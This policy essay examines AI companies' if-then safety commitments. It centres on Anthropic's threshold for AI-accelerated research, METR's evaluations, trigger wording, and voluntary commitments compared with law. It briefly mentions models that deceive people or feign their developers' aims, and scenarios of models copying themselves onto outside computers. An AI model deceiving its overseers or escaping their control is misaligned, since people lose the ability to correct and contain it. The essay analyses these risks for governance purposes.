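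Time may be the greater constraint. Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the following January, and that acting sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote or special powers. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers.

The two groups behind the joint statement agreed for different reasons, and they may not agree on all of the new proposals. Both have already endorsed independent audits. A cap on recursive self-improvement is harder to agree on, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the process to lead to superintelligence and so have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a cap.

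## If-then safety commitments by AI companies

People who won't accept a cap on recursive self-improvement today might accept one that starts only once AI has sped up research by a specified amount. AI companies have made such conditional promises since 2023, and policy researchers call them if-then commitments. If a model has a specified capability, the company must put specified safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, developing it further.

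Anthropic published the first if-then safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea that year and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could guide a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it couldn't do both, it should neither release nor keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development as its models approached that capability.

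Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments as a compromise. People who think the triggering capability is imminent expect the commitments to bring important safeguards soon, while people who think the capability may never appear expect them to require little more than testing.

The sceptics' losses depend on how early the trigger fires. The ideal test would be an experiment in which novices tried to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to give competent weapons advice, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Sceptics lose out from any false alarms. In the earlier trigger plan, B gave the trigger a 2% chance of firing and expected to gain 0.5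 units if it gave timely warning of 90% of catastrophes. If a buffer raised that chance to 5%, B's expected loss from the trigger firing would rise from 0.4 units to 1, and B would refuse to sign.

### Who can rewrite the trigger

The table shows the three most detailed company frameworks as Karnofsky described them in 2024.

| Company | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A "high" or "critical" rating in one of four risk categories | No release at "high" and no further development at "critical", unless safeguards lower the rating |
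| Anthropic | A capability that substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, starting with biological weapons | Stronger protection against theft and misuse, and a pause if this isn't ready |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Safeguards that the company picks case by case, and a pause or extra precautions if they aren't ready |

Each company wrote its own framework and can change it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes a similar provision at Anthropic and points out that it relaxes the commitment. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic separated its own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following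 them unilaterally." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

Some revisions correct real faults. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. The July policy includes a test for such a speedup.

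The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have promised in 2020. They might have agreed to pause if AI systems seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. But nobody made that promise, and in hindsight anyone can pick a trigger that has already fired. Still, people may get used to a warning once it arrives, which is a good reason to write triggers down early and make them hard to change. For instance, A and B could agree that any change needs the consent of both.

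### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's July policy contains two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on how fast its models are improving, and requires all of the following:

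- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in a single year.
- This is a doubling both of the pace it would expect without much help from AI and of the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress is likely to accelerate further.

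*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers must become about 10 times as productive for the pace of AI progress to double. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

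A trigger set at doubled productivity would fire much earlier. On the same assumptions, methods would improve √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. If methods and computing power had contributed equally to progress before, the overall pace would rise by only about 21%. A would prefer the earlier warning, while B would prefer to wait until the pace doubles, which is stronger evidence that something unusual is happening.

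### Who measures

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and outside evaluators check its reasoning. One evaluator, METR, agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section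 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

The public statement was therefore defensible, but it made a borderline case look clear. A sceptic could have cited it in good faith as proof that the trigger was still some way off.

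METR also sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They published their conclusions on 5 November. The table gives their estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, compared with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

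| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

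Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies well inside these ranges, so the published numbers do not show whether the company had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that it had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

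That is a reasonable motive, and even someone who fears rapid progress might share it. But B has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the grounds for it, on the question where B most needs convincing. The terms were at least better than when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that earlier review, though it neither did so nor made any redactions. Most developers' thresholds are even harder to check. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, find that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when one has been crossed.

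### Whether the alarm comes early enough

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

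A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores measure the results of past research, so a trigger that relies on them will fire late. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce it. With progress at double speed, that delay is equivalent to nearly eight months at the old rate.

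A trigger that can fire on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for those models were among the evidence METR could not publish. Triggers appeal to sceptics because they replace the other side's predictions with something both sides can observe. If a trigger can fire on a prediction, the two sides have to argue about forecasts again.

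The forecast came from the company that the trigger would restrain, which makes it more credible than one from a campaigner. But Anthropic also had something to gain from it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, observes that the earlier warning to investors supported the company's claim to technical leadership while also pointing to possible safety constraints.

### Whether the response is fixed in advance

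Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to less than its importance might suggest. Zinner lists the measures that the policy links to it:

- recording all critical AI development work, and using AI to look for dangerous conduct by "humans as well as AI systems themselves"
- ambitious research on security
- systematic tests of whether models pursue the goals people intend
- internal tests of the safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them
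- risk reports, with outside review

None of these measures requires slower research. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its goal for the internal tests on 6 October, five weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. In that announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic did announce a slowdown on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later models. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a first step towards a law he would like to see, and did not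 present it as something the threshold required. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* had already called for slower progress. In October, the company had promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic may have acted sooner because it had met the threshold, but nobody could have predicted the 14-day wait from the policy. Anyone who expected either a pause or no slowdown at all was wrong.

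The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Each of these longer waits could give evaluators enough time to finish an assessment as long as METR's before the next generation.

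### The wording of a trigger

Even a well-measured trigger can fail because of its wording. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out.

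Such a result is acceptable in a forecasting question. But if A and B had made their safeguards depend on the same wording, the safeguards would not have taken effect, even though a major government had just restricted two advanced models. B could have insisted on the exact text, and A would have felt cheated. California's SB 53 had a similar gap when the attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation.

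Broader wording can cover too much. "Restricts access to an AI model" would have covered the June order, but it might also cover a routine export rule unrelated to safety. The parties can find some of these problems in advance by testing a draft on awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of such cases and that companies file plans for what they would do in each.

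### Voluntary triggers or law

Karnofsky defends voluntary commitments partly as prototypes. Companies can try out different tests and safeguards, and regulators can later adopt those that work. This argument is strong when nobody yet knows how to measure the dangerous capability, since a legislature that wrote a poor test into law might take years to correct it. Amodei says good practices also spread without being required. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected voluntary restraint to take the place of state action.

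The objection is that a company can keep its promise and stay competitive only if its rivals show similar restraint. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. In experiments they cite on climate cooperation, people stopped contributing when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to contribute less, and so contributed less. AI companies have the same difficulty when their thresholds differ and outsiders cannot confirm when one has been crossed. A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards after a rival does so makes this worse, because the least careful company can then release the others from their promises.

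Anthropic's own conduct supports both sides. It slowed down a little though no law required it, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. But two weeks is a weak test of commercial pressure, and the company does not want to go much further alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from its October filing that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei now wants a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower overall pace. He still thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable.

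For B, a legal trigger need not be much more burdensome than a voluntary one, because neither requires anything beyond testing if the capability never appears. B should worry more about whether officials will word the trigger well and measure it honestly. Enforcement matters far more to A than to B. With timely warning of 90% of catastrophes, the earlier trigger plan is worth 80 units to A and 0.5 to B if the safeguards are certain to follow. If the company has only an even chance of keeping its promise, those values halve to 40 and 0.25. A could therefore offer B a lot in return for making the promise binding and still be better off.

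Mengesha's registry would combine the two approaches. Companies would write their own if-then plans, and the authority would date and compare them. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if its trigger condition was met and it failed to act. Companies might file weak plans, so Mengesha would reward better ones with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. He expects resistance, because a written trigger takes away discretion that managers value under competitive pressure.

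*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend if-then commitments to states, which would promise to act if AI systems reached agreed danger levels and would have an interest in checking one another. One reader objected that countries would race to those levels and then have to hope they could stop. Whether they could stop depends on how much warning they got, and in 2026 one company took months to decide that it had crossed its own threshold.

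Governments would also need to be able to respond. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to shut the computers down. A law that specified a trigger but did not assign these duties would have the same weakness as the company policies, because people would have to work out the response after the trigger was met.
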